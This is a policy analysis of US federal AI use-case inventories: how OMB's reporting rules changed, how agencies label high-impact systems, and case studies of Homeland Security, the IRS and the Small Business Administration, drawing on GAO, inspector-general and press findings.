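| Reported uses | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 33 | 18 | 425 |
| Department of Energy | 178 | 79 | 340 |
| All agencies | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |

NASA reported 390 AI uses in the first inventory, then 33, 18 and 425 in the next three. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that neither NASA's strategy nor its use of AI had changed much in 2025. She attributed the increase to changes in the reporting requirements and to feedback on NASA's 2024 list, and said the new list included research and development projects that NASA had previously left out.

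OMB changed its rule on research between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it excluded research and development, using a broad budget definition that includes devising new applications of existing knowledge. Agencies had to list such a project only if it influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement to move into operations. Officials at NASA and Energy told GAO that their totals fell because of this clarification. In 2025 OMB excluded only basic and applied research, and told agencies to list any research whose purpose was to develop a particular AI application for their own use. A tool that NASA was building for its own engineers could therefore be excluded in 2024 and listed in 2025, even if the tool itself had not changed.

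NASA's 407 additional uses account for 28% of the government-wide increase of 1,478, and Energy's 261 account for another 18%. Without NASA, the total would have grown by 51%, and without both agencies, by 40%. Between 2023 and 2024, the two agencies distorted the total in the opposite direction. Their combined count fell from 211 uses to 97, while the count at the other nine agencies in GAO's study rose from 360 to 1,013.

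A different rule probably lowered the 2025 total of 3,611. OMB decided it was "impracticable to require individualized reporting" of AI in ordinary commercial software, and listed 20 common uses that an agency can report once for the whole organisation. They include drafting documents, summarizing long reports, writing code, sorting email and unlocking a phone by face recognition. The total excludes uses reported this way, but not all agencies seem to have used this option, since Government Executive found 102 individual entries involving versions of Microsoft's Copilot.

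Some of the growth is surely real. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said at a FedScoop event that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, whether the rise came from better reporting or new uses, she said, "It's probably both and also NASA."

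### Who decides what is high-impact

Agencies labeled 351 AI uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 and 445 as high-impact in 2025. Their share of all uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, partly because NASA added hundreds of entries and has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the share fell from about 17% to 14%.

The risk labels are concentrated in a few agencies. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Justice Department had 269 of the 351. Veterans Affairs labeled 63% of its uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services labeled four of its 271. Both departments deal with health care, and their work probably does not differ enough to explain the gap. The Interior Department listed 180 uses and labeled none.

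The agency decides whether a use is high-impact, based on whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a consequential decision. Young had already used those words in her definitions, though accounts of the 2025 rules often treat the test as new. The main change was in when OMB presumes certain listed uses to be risky, such as detecting benefit fraud, screening job applicants and assessing patients. In 2024 the presumption applied if the AI could "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under the 2025 rules it applies only if the AI serves as a principal basis for the decision.

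Vought also made it easier to set the presumption aside. Young had required the chief AI officer to make that decision personally, based on a documented risk assessment, and to report the decision and the evidence to OMB within 30 days. Under the 2025 memo, an "appropriate agency official" documents the decision and notifies the chief AI officer, who gives the documentation to OMB on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision.

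An agency might use software to score benefit claims for likely fraud, with a caseworker reviewing the high scores and deciding whether to hold payment. Under the 2024 rules, the agency would have had to treat the software as rights-impacting, because it clearly influences the outcome, or document why it was not. Under the 2025 rules, an official could argue that the caseworker's judgment is the basis for the decision and the score only prompts a review. This argument is not strong, because Vought's memo allows a use to be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it, and the phrase "a principal basis" allows for more than one. But the agency does not need outside approval to decide that the software is not high-impact.

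In 2025, agencies marked 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, while 445 kept the label. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies cited the principal-basis test as their reason, and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said the wording probably confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine. Her test would cover many more systems, including some with trivial influence, so agencies would have more safeguards to apply and might apply them less carefully.

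In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the Office of Personnel Management gives guidance on one category on OMB's list. It tells agencies to treat AI for pre-employment screening as high-impact unless they determine otherwise in writing, and says they should not treat the analysis as a barrier to adoption.

### The Brookings study

The most detailed independent analysis of the new inventories is Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, which Brookings published on April 15, 2026. She compared the inventories from 2023 to 2025 and interviewed 11 current and former employees at eight agencies. She also used federal job listings and public comments to the White House, mainly to study hiring and other obstacles to adoption.

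Wirtschafter had to match the 2024 and 2025 entries by agency and name to check whether agencies had changed their risk labels. OMB requires a unique identifier for each use, but it lets agencies delete that column from the public version, and OMB's own combined 2024 file left it out. The 2025 lists from Health and Human Services, Education, State, the General Services Administration and some other agencies had no identifiers. If an agency renamed a system between the two years, the match failed.

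She could match more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with a risk label in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 had lost the label. Another eight gained it, including uses in health care billing and diagnosis. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including a system that helps FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

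Wirtschafter could follow 207 of the 351 uses that carried a label in 2024. Agencies kept the label on 175 of them, or about 85%, which suggests that there was no wholesale relabeling. That finding leaves out the other 144 uses, which have no match in 2025. Agencies may have retired, renamed or withheld them. Up to 17 belonged to the US Agency for International Development, which the administration shut down in 2025. Similarly, 262 of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025 have no counterpart in 2024, labeled or unlabeled. An overseer who wanted to know what happened to a particular risky system would often have to ask the agency.

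Wirtschafter also found that officials applied the test inconsistently. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement took a use off the high-impact list when its output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label on uses whose output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classed it as high-impact. The government has used PATTERN to help decide who is eligible for early release, and neither entry explains how the department manages the tool's risks.

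Wirtschafter's most important finding is that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information about risk. These are the systems OMB cares about most, and the questions are mostly multiple choice. However, an incomplete entry does not prove that the agency has no safeguards. Wirtschafter counted an entry as incomplete if even one of nine answers was missing, or if the agency had marked a safeguard as "in process" on a system already in use. Agencies also first posted these lists in early 2026, before the April 3 deadline for putting the safeguards in place, so an agency that wrote "in process" in January may have been both honest and on schedule.

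After April 3, agencies no longer had that excuse. OMB had told them to update their inventories to reflect the deadline, and FedScoop reported that several changed theirs around that time. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label from a use. Removing the label complies with the rules as fully as adding the safeguards does, and it takes much less work. FedScoop described changes to inventory entries but did not report that agencies had switched off any systems.

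OMB could have prevented many of the gaps. Its instructions provide for it to review submissions with agencies against the required fields, and it had more than three months between the December 22 submission date and the publication of the combined file. The 85% figure suggests that OMB did not insist on complete answers, and it apparently did not in 2022 either.

The safeguards also do not apply to every system in the total. Wirtschafter found that nearly 60% of the 2025 uses with a known stage were pilots or had not yet reached deployment. The nine risk questions do not apply to any of these, even those the agency labeled high-impact, and pilots that meet certain conditions are also exempt from the safeguards. These exemptions are reasonable for a two-month trial with volunteers, but OMB set no maximum length for a pilot.

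### Compliance plans and AI strategies

Agencies also had to write narrative documents. Young required each agency to send OMB a plan for complying with M-24-10 and post it online within 180 days, by September 24, 2024, or else declare in writing that it did not use AI and did not expect to. The 24 large agencies then had until March 28, 2025 to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI. Six days later, Vought replaced the memo and required new plans and strategies by September 30, 2025, so the first plans, which were supposed to last two years, went out of date after about six months.

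Congress asked for a template for agency plans, and both Young and Vought promised one. A template makes agencies easier to compare, but it also makes boilerplate easier to write, because an official can complete a plan by restating each requirement in the future tense. For example, an agency can write that it will establish a process for reviewing high-impact AI whether it has done the work or only copied the memo.

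The plans would be more useful if they had to cover particular systems, as those under the 2020 order did. Plans under the two later memos, such as the Small Business Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), describe how the agency as a whole will comply, and an agency can write one without naming a single system that needs work. The 2025 strategies come closer to covering particular systems, because the large agencies must list the current and planned uses that matter most to their missions. But Vought asked for that list to speed up adoption, and the strategies are mostly about infrastructure, data and staff.

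Comparing the documents also takes more work now. Brookings notes that AI.gov used to bring together each agency's chief AI officer, compliance plan and use cases. The site now carries remarks, fact sheets and executive actions, and readers have to visit each agency's website.

### Simpler reporting and lost detail

The administration argues for a lighter form because it says paperwork slows down useful technology. The White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, as saying that agencies had fallen behind on AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Vought told agencies to keep risk management in proportion to the risk. The inventories provide some support for the administration's argument. Wirtschafter found that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI uses, sometimes more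 than once, and these entries do not make anyone safer.

Removing many of the questions did not weaken oversight. In 2024 agencies had to report how long they had waited for developer tools and whether they had received timely communication about computing resources. The answers may have helped OMB find bottlenecks, but they did not concern a system's effects on the public. *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*, an article in FEDmanager, a newsletter for federal managers, notes that OMB also merged several date questions into one.

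Other deletions are harder to justify as reducing agencies' burden. OMB dropped the question about disparities between demographic groups, which applied only to the 351 risky systems government-wide and was one of two risk questions without a menu of answers. It also stopped asking for contract numbers, which the CIO Council's summary of the 2024 results, *AI in Action*, had presented as a way to make AI buying and development more transparent. A vendor's name is easier for most readers to understand, but a contract number identifies a specific contract. Wirtschafter found that, even with the simpler question, most 2025 entries had no details about how the agency had developed the system.

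The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, asked OMB to keep the 2024 rules a month before OMB replaced them. The group's *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) credits those rules with a major leap in transparency. It bases this partly on the rise in the number of reported uses, which is weak evidence because the total depends heavily on the definition of research. The group later described the new memo more mildly, as having similar elements in a more flexible, agency-driven model.

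Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had explained in its 2024 inventory how it managed risk and protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but that the 2025 version was less detailed. She said the department might be taking the same care without publishing it, but she now had much less confidence that it was. Veterans Affairs reported nearly half of the government's high-impact uses in 2025, so a loss of detail there affects more high-impact systems than it would at any other agency.

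## The Department of Homeland Security

Auditors, litigants and journalists have examined the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory more closely than any other agency's. The department includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the border, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers. An AI mistake at any of them can deprive someone of their liberty, and many of the people affected cannot easily complain.

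The department's list of AI uses grew from 21 entries in 2022 to 67 in 2023. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* counted 158 active uses in the 2024 edition, and the January 2026 edition had 238 entries. These totals leave out classified or sensitive uses, as the department explains in *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), its plain-language version of the list. Because the department does so much policing, that exclusion could cover many uses.

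### Two cybersecurity tools

From September 2022 to February 2024, GAO audited the department's use of AI for cybersecurity (report GAO-24-106246). It started from the department's 2022 inventory, where it found two cybersecurity entries, both from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government networks. One was Automated Scoring and Feedback. The other was Automated PII Detection, which looks for personally identifiable information, such as names, in threat reports from outside partners so that CISA does not pass it on needlessly.

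Officials told the auditors that the scoring tool was not AI. The department had a procedure for reviewing entries before adding them to the list, but it acknowledged that the procedure did not confirm whether they were AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) quotes GAO's view that the error "raises questions about the overall reliability" of the inventory. GAO examined only two entries, too few to estimate an error rate for the other 19. The gap in the procedure is more serious because it affected the whole list. Because GAO worked from the list, its check could not find tools that CISA had left off.

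GAO then compared CISA's management of the remaining tool with 11 practices from GAO's framework for accountable AI. CISA fully followed four and followed five to some degree. It did not follow the other two, which were to document where the tool's data came from and to assess whether the data were reliable.

The department agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and acted on them between September 2024 and January 2025. GAO has closed them all as implemented. CISA now measures how often the tool raises false alarms and how long a report takes to go out after a detection, and analysts check the figures every month. CISA also wrote testing procedures and a monitoring plan.

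This case narrowly passes the strict test, which requires a named system to have changed because of a report. CISA started measuring the system's errors, and GAO records that CISA developed those measures in response to the audit. But much of what CISA produced was documents, and GAO's notes do not show whether the error rate fell. GAO had found the system by reading the inventory, although it could presumably have got the name by asking CISA.

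The speed is striking because GAO still listed the larger audit's recommendation on the department's inventory as open in July 2025, 19 months after making it. Seven of the eight recommendations here concerned one tool at one agency, and the work they required did not change every year.

GAO's other recommendation was that the department verify the accuracy of its inventory entries. In October 2024 it issued guidance that makes an inventory manager in each component, such as ICE or CBP, responsible for accuracy. A department-wide lead then reviews what the components submit. GAO closed the recommendation after seeing the guidance, so the closure is evidence that a procedure exists, not that the entries became accurate.

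### The inspector general's audit

The department's inspector general published a broader audit of its AI governance in early 2025. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025), the auditors praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and for taking inventory of its components' AI, but identified 20 areas that needed improvement.

According to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*, the audit found that the department had documented 13 AI uses at least a year after it should have reported them. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the finding that the department and its components "did not have a formalized process to identify, review, and validate" the data in their AI reports. This seems to contradict GAO, which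 had accepted the October 2024 guidance as such a process. Most likely, the inspector general was looking at inventories that the department had compiled before the guidance.

Accounts differ on the audit's best-known figure, 66 missing uses. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department initially omitted 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system, from its mandatory reporting. According to EconoTimes, the department listed the 66 in its internal inventory but kept them off the public one without a formal justification. If the uses were missing from the mandatory reports altogether, OMB may not have known about them either. If they were missing only from the public list, the department's fault was failing to record its reasons, and it may have had good reasons for withholding some of them, since the rules protect sensitive law enforcement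 information.

Either way, 66 is a large number of omissions. If they date from about the same time as the 2023 list, which had 67 entries, the public could see roughly half of the department's AI.

People outside the department had already noticed that facial recognition was missing from its inventory. The department added facial comparison tools late, in November 2023. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, called the lack of promptness and completeness "concerning" and said that inventories are only as valuable as agencies' compliance with them (EPIC, 2023).

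The inspector general also looked at the two offices that should protect people from the department's AI. The Privacy Office had no formal way to track which privacy reviews it still had to do. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had drafted but not finished a framework for assessing AI risks. Both offices were short of resources, so they would have had little capacity to act on an accurate entry.

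### ICE's internal list

Three advocacy groups, Just Futures Law, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained records of the AI that ICE and CBP were using. The records showed that ICE had roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory at the time listed 23 (Mackler, 2026, *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*).

The gap of 19 probably overstates how much ICE was hiding. The public list came out yearly, so it would have missed tools ICE had adopted since the last edition. The counts also use different units, since one tool can have several use cases, and ICE could lawfully withhold sensitive uses. Still, ICE published only 55% of its count, close to the rough half that the inspector general's figure implies. The two estimates came from different people working from different records, so it is fairly clear that the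 early public lists were seriously incomplete.

The records list about 75 systems at CBP, 62 of them active. Mackler notes that CBP's public page now lists roughly 60 active uses. The similar totals are encouraging, but they do not prove that the same systems are on both lists.

The records also show how hard it is for affected people to report a problem. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides asylum claims, uses software that flags applications for extra scrutiny. The agency expanded the software nationally before the department had approved a legally required privacy assessment. It does not tell applicants when the software flags them, and its officers need special authorization to bring up the software's findings in an interview. An applicant who is denied asylum cannot know whether the software played a part, and a lawyer investigating this would have to start from an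 inventory entry or a lawsuit.

Mackler, an immigration lawyer who argues for stronger controls, sometimes claims more than her figures support. She warns about agencies that disclose only a small fraction of their AI tools, but 23 of 42 is more than half. Her stronger point is that the department alone judges which systems are too sensitive to publish. Just Futures Law is suing again to find out more.

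### The January 2026 inventory

The department published its 2025 inventory of AI uses on January 28, 2026. ICE reported 51 uses, nearly double its 2024 total, and CBP reported 83. Nextgov counted 86 uses in law enforcement, 35 of which the department classed as high-impact.

FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department classed 51 of its 205 active AI uses as high-impact and 108 as not. It put the other 46 in a category for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agency has determined are not. The department's ratio of high-impact uses to uses in that category was close to one to one, compared with about four to one across the whole government.

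The department has some excuse for that, because OMB's presumption covers many law enforcement and biometric uses and so includes more minor tools here than it would at an agency like NASA. For most of the 46, the department's reason was that the AI only supports a decision and is not its principal basis.

The most disputed of the 46 is ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), which ICE bought from the data company Palantir. ICE officers use it to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. The department argues that the software's output is "limited to normalized address data" and that officers check each lead before they act. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this kind of defense a fallacy. She points to reporting by 404 Media, a technology news site, that ICE uses the app to map potential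 deportation targets in an area.

Whether ELITE is high-impact depends largely on which decision is being considered. Reading an address off a form involves no judgment about anyone, and ELITE contributes very little to the decision whether to deport a person. But when officers decide which house to visit on a given morning, the address is most of what they need, and a wrong one sends them to the wrong family. Vought's memo lets a use be high-impact even when a human oversees it, so the department's point that officers check the leads does not settle whether ELITE qualifies.

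Mobile Fortify was also new to the list. ICE and CBP agents use this phone app to photograph a person's face or take fingerprints and compare them with government records. Agents had been using it since May 2025, but FedScoop described it as a new entry in January 2026, so the department's summer 2025 update evidently left it out. 404 Media revealed the app before the department listed it.

The department did classify Mobile Fortify as high-impact, and ICE's answers to the risk questions were unusually informative. ICE reported that it had not finished an impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. It was still developing a way to monitor for privacy and civil liberties violations, and it had no fail-safe or appeal process. Readers of the entry could learn that agents were identifying people on the street with software that lacked most of the required safeguards, and that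 ICE had until April 3 to add them or stop using the app.

### The revised list

The department did not publish a new inventory by April 3. EconoTimes dates the revised version to June 12, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported in July that the department had just posted it. In the revised version, most of the risk answers for high-impact uses were complete. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, asked what had been happening with the incomplete ones between April and July. FedScoop does not report that the department suspended any tool for lacking the safeguards.

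Several entries gave the public less information after the revision. In January, CBP classed Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity as high-impact and answered the risk questions. In the revision, it moved the tool to the "determined not" category without giving a reason and deleted the answers. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," said Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the same center.

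OMB's form requires those answers only for deployed high-impact uses, so someone may have cleared the fields because they no longer applied. But CBP could have left the answers in place. The missing reason is harder to excuse, because OMB tells agencies to publish a summary of each such decision. The department did give a reason for the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use in screening visa applications. It wrote that the tool works as a search function and is not a principal basis for any decision.

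ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis tool had a similar history. ICE put it into operation in September 2025, but the revised list made it a pilot again, without explanation. ICE also removed all the answers about safeguards, which had read "in-progress". The exemption for pilots may now cover the tool, but one that had been operational for most of a year does not look like a short trial, and drivers cannot really opt out of a camera that reads license plates.

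In January, ICE listed Real-Time Language Translation Services as not yet deployed, but the revised entry gives a start date of June 2025. The tool had already been in use for seven months by January, and about a year passed before a public record showed that it had launched. The department classes the tool as high-impact because ICE uses it in immigration interviews, where a bad translation could damage someone's case. Bowman praised the new entry as "what a good disclosure looks like" because ICE named the vendor, the risks and its steps to address them. He also said that ICE, intentionally or not, had hidden the tool from the public.

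The Coast Guard had likewise listed FLIR 280 HD, which detects people in distress in the water, as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. An agency does not have to answer the risk questions for a high-impact tool that it lists as a pilot or a plan, so both January errors exempted working tools from those questions. Neither error is evidence that anyone meant to avoid the questions, but both got through the review process that the department had set up in October 2024 and that GAO had accepted.

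In one case, the department reclassified TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool, as high-impact and described its safeguards. Bowman took this as a sign that reclassification can work. TSA put the tool into use on June 11, more than two months after the deadline, and said that an appeal process did not apply. Bowman disagreed because the tool could lead officers to stop or detain a passenger.

### Required information and useful information

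According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the information GAO had called for in its 2023 recommendation. In October, Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford (2026) were much more critical, arguing in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the public cannot judge the risks of specific systems from the inventory, and that the department and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal standards.

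The two findings are compatible because GAO was checking whether the required fields held answers, and "in-progress" counts as an answer. That check would not show that the translation tool was already in use, because the tool's entry was complete but wrong. GAO also did its check in February, before CBP and ICE erased their answers. A new check might still pass the revised list, because OMB does not require risk answers for pilots or for uses that an agency has decided are not high-impact.

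The evidence since February favors the critics on whether the department met the standards. The department was at least two months late with the list update due in April, and it gave no public reason for CBP's downgrade.

ICE's revised entry for Mobile Fortify shows how completed fields can still be of little use. OMB asks whether the agency has a process for monitoring harms to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. In January ICE answered that it was still developing one. By June its answer was "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." OMB's form encourages this kind of boilerplate because agencies choose the answer from a menu, and the sentence would fit any system in the government. ICE does not say what the protocols are, who runs them, how often the app has matched a face to the wrong person, or what agents do when that happens.

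Those omissions are more worrying because ICE states elsewhere in the entry that the matching models belong to CBP and that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate them. ICE may still monitor the harm from software that another agency tests, but the reader cannot tell from the entry whether it knows the app's error rate. The unfinished January answers had given a committee more to ask about.

### What changed in practice

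The table lists the main events that followed disclosure, or that people have linked to it, and the inventory's role in each. The inventory was a "source" if it supplied facts to people who acted for their own reasons. It would be a "cause" if the event probably would not have happened without the reporting mandate.

| Event | What came before it | Role of the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| CISA began measuring the errors of Automated PII Detection | GAO picked the tool from the 2022 inventory | Source |
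| Advocates showed that ICE had published 23 of 42 tools | A lawsuit for internal records | Source, as the public half of the comparison |
| Democratic lawmakers scrutinized Mobile Fortify | 404 Media's reporting | Coincidence, since the app was not yet listed |
| Reporters and critics described Mobile Fortify's missing safeguards | ICE's January 2026 answers | Source |
| Critics disputed ELITE's exemption from the safeguards | 404 Media's reporting and the department's published reason | Source |
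| ICE retired Hurricane Score | Years of use, then the April 3 deadline | Possible cause, unproven |
| ICE retired its AI résumé screener | An NBC report of an error in what may be the same tool, and the deadline | Possible cause, but the press is as likely |
| The Coast Guard retired FLIR 280 HD | The deadline | Possible cause, unproven |
| CBP retired a tool for writing code | No known event | Coincidence, since the safeguards did not apply |

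Hurricane Score is the most important of the retired systems. ICE had used it since February 2019 on people supervised in their communities during their immigration cases. The algorithm rated each person's risk of absconding from one to five, with five the highest. Mackler describes a design flaw in which closer supervision raised a person's score, and the higher score could then justify closer supervision. If ICE supervised two people with identical records differently, the algorithm would tend to give the more closely supervised person a higher score.

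ICE stopped using the score sometime between January and July 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. The deadline is another plausible explanation. To keep a high-impact tool, ICE would have needed an impact assessment and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal, and a score based partly on demographic data would have been awkward to justify in writing. ICE may also have found a replacement. The inventory gives no reasons for retirements.

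The pattern of retirements is slight evidence that the deadline had an effect. Three of the four tools that the department retired were high-impact, compared with about a quarter of its active uses in January. If the department had picked four tools at random, at least three would have been high-impact only about one time in twenty. But high-impact tools also attract more lawsuits and bad press, which could also explain the pattern, and four tools is a very small sample.

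The department also deleted its entry for AskTSA without marking the tool as retired or giving a reason. AskTSA had been helping TSA staff sort and summarize passengers' questions since December 2024, and TSA may still be using it. OMB's lighter rule for common commercial software might explain the deletion, but readers can't check whether it does.

Reporters broke the biggest stories without the inventory. The inventory listed Mobile Fortify months after the press had revealed the app and lawmakers had begun to object. It added the department's own admission about the safeguards, which a reporter would otherwise have needed a leak or a lawsuit to obtain. FedScoop doesn't describe any congressional letter that quotes an inventory entry.

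Advocacy groups have made the most sustained use of the lists. Just Futures Law and Mijente began researching the department's AI in early 2024 and published a report that year. Shah (2025) then analyzed the 2024 inventory in *Five Findings from an Analysis*. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, from the Washington policy institute New America, describes the lists as a valuable form of transparency and warns that unreliable or biased tools can cause harm. None of this work has produced a documented change to an ICE or CBP system, though the lawsuits continue.

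Meanwhile, the department has loosened its own rules. In October 2026 it issued a new AI policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on particular uses, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. These waivers presumably cannot override OMB's safeguards, which the department does not control.

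## The Small Business Administration and the Internal Revenue Service

Critics of Homeland Security could dispute the entries in its inventories. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and helps them win government contracts, published no AI inventory for 2021 through 2024. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury Department's tax agency, kept a long list with many faults. GAO published audits covering the IRS's reporting in March 2026 and SBA's in May. Both agencies answered the auditors' questions, which some agencies refused to do in another audit.

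### Four years without a list

SBA's reporting is a side topic in GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (GAO-26-107828), which is mostly about how AI could help agencies work with small firms. Two members of the House Small Business Committee, Nydia Velázquez and Hillary Scholten, requested the review. The table adds later events to GAO's chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | SBA adopts a machine-learning model to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs |
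| 2021–2023 | SBA publishes no inventory |
| 2024 | SBA compiles an internal list of 21 uses and promises a public inventory by December, but none appears |
| September 2024 | GAO begins its audit |
| March 2025 | SBA pauses all its AI |
| June–December 2025 | SBA starts seven pilots or earlier-stage projects |
| January 28, 2026 | OMB's deadline for the 2025 inventories passes |
| March 12, 2026 | SBA publishes its first inventory, with seven uses |
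| May 2026 | GAO publishes its report, and the House committee approves a reporting bill |
| June 23, 2026 | The House passes the bill |
| September 28, 2026 | SBA's inspector general publishes an advisory on its AI governance |

SBA officials told GAO they had believed the agency had no AI uses to publish for 2021 through 2023. They had missed the pandemic fraud model, which was in use and which GAO judged publicly reportable. They had asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer, which is why they missed it.

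This mistake also undermines part of GAO's December 2023 audit, which gave SBA a clean score because it reported no AI. SBA had overlooked its AI, yet it scored better than an agency that listed its AI but left a field blank.

In 2024, SBA introduced a central form for collecting AI uses from the whole agency and compiled the list of 21. It also published a plan for complying with OMB's new memo and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December. Officials could not tell GAO why the inventory never appeared, whether SBA had sent the list to OMB, or whether any policy governed the process. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left. GAO does not report asking OMB whether it had received the list.

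By March 2025 SBA had retired, paused or never deployed each of the 21 uses. Officials said the pause gave them time to check AI projects against new executive orders and a new chief information officer's priorities. None of the 21 is in the March 2026 inventory, whose seven uses all began after the pause. OMB tells agencies to list uses they retired within the past year, so perhaps SBA should have included some of the 21.

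The seven entries are also misleading. GAO notes that they list operational dates in 2025, so readers of the inventory would reasonably have concluded that SBA was already running seven AI systems. But officials told the auditors that these projects were in early development, had no end users and were not close to full implementation.

### What prompted the first inventory

Congress's bills could not have prompted SBA to publish, because members introduced the first of them on May 4, almost eight weeks later. Representative Johnny Olszewski described an earlier congressional letter in a floor debate reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026). He said that after New York City launched an AI chatbot for small businesses in 2023, the committee wrote to OMB and urged it to adopt safeguards in case federal agencies did something similar. That letter was not addressed to SBA and, by his account,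 did not concern inventories. Velázquez and Scholten's request for the GAO review was a more relevant contribution from Congress.

OMB's deadline is a more likely explanation for the publication. In September 2025, SBA officials told GAO that they planned to publish on OMB's schedule, and they published 43 days late. But SBA had missed OMB's deadlines in earlier years, even in 2024, when it had a list ready.

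The audit was new, but it does not fully explain why SBA published its inventory either. GAO had been auditing for about three months when SBA broke its promise to publish by December 2024. In February 2026, with the latest deadline already past, officials told the auditors they were still working out who should be responsible for the inventory. SBA published it within about six weeks. The deadline probably gave SBA a date to aim for, and the prospect of a critical GAO report probably made it harder to skip another year.

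A third possibility is that SBA published because its management changed. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that several people held the chief information officer's post early in the second Trump administration before Hartley Caldwell took it. Once settled in the post, Caldwell may have turned to a neglected task. The dates fit this explanation too, but GAO does not say what prompted SBA to publish.

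GAO's one recommendation was that SBA write policies and procedures for its inventory reporting, define who is responsible, and document its decisions. SBA agreed. The recommendation addresses the right problem, since SBA lost its 2024 inventory when the people who knew about it left. In May 2026, GAO listed the recommendation as open.

### Bills in the House

Scholten introduced the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (H.R. 8664) in the House on the day GAO published its report. The bill would make GAO's recommendation a legal requirement and give SBA 45 days to send Congress a plan with a timeline for each action.

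The committee advanced a different bill, H.R. 8881, from Representatives Brad Finstad and George Latimer. FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA* reports that the committee approved it unanimously in May, a few weeks after GAO's findings. The House passed it on June 23, but it still needed Senate approval before the congressional term ends in January.

GAO certainly influenced H.R. 8664, which cites its report by number. Its influence on H.R. 8881 is less clear. FedScoop presents the bill as a response to the audit, but none of the members who spoke in the June debate mentioned GAO or the missing inventories. They talked about fraud, customer service and keeping humans involved in decisions. The committee was already working on AI, and in January the House had passed two of the committee's bills to help small businesses use the technology.

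H.R. 8881 would fix one weakness of the existing mandate by requiring SBA to report to committees of Congress every year and then brief them within 30 days. The inventory law requires neither the reports nor the briefings. The new duty would also have no end date.

The bill would require SBA to report on its "use of artificial intelligence and machine learning", and on the benefits and risks, but not to list its systems, so SBA could probably comply with a general essay. The bill also takes its definition of AI from the 2020 statute, while OMB's inventory rules use the 2018 one. SBA would then owe two reports under different definitions of AI, a mismatch that had already confused agencies in the first inventory round.

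### The missing fraud pilot

SBA's inspector general found a more serious gap than the late publication. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that, according to a management advisory from the inspector general, the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic assistance loans. Bracken links the pilot to a $300,000 contract that SBA signed with Palantir in January 2026 for what contracting documents call a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". In July, SBA said it was expanding its work with Palantir.

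Wrongly flagging a borrower for fraud can do them a lot of harm. Smith (2026) reports in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* that SBA had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over $10 billion in suspected pandemic fraud. Smith does not say how many of them Palantir's software had identified.

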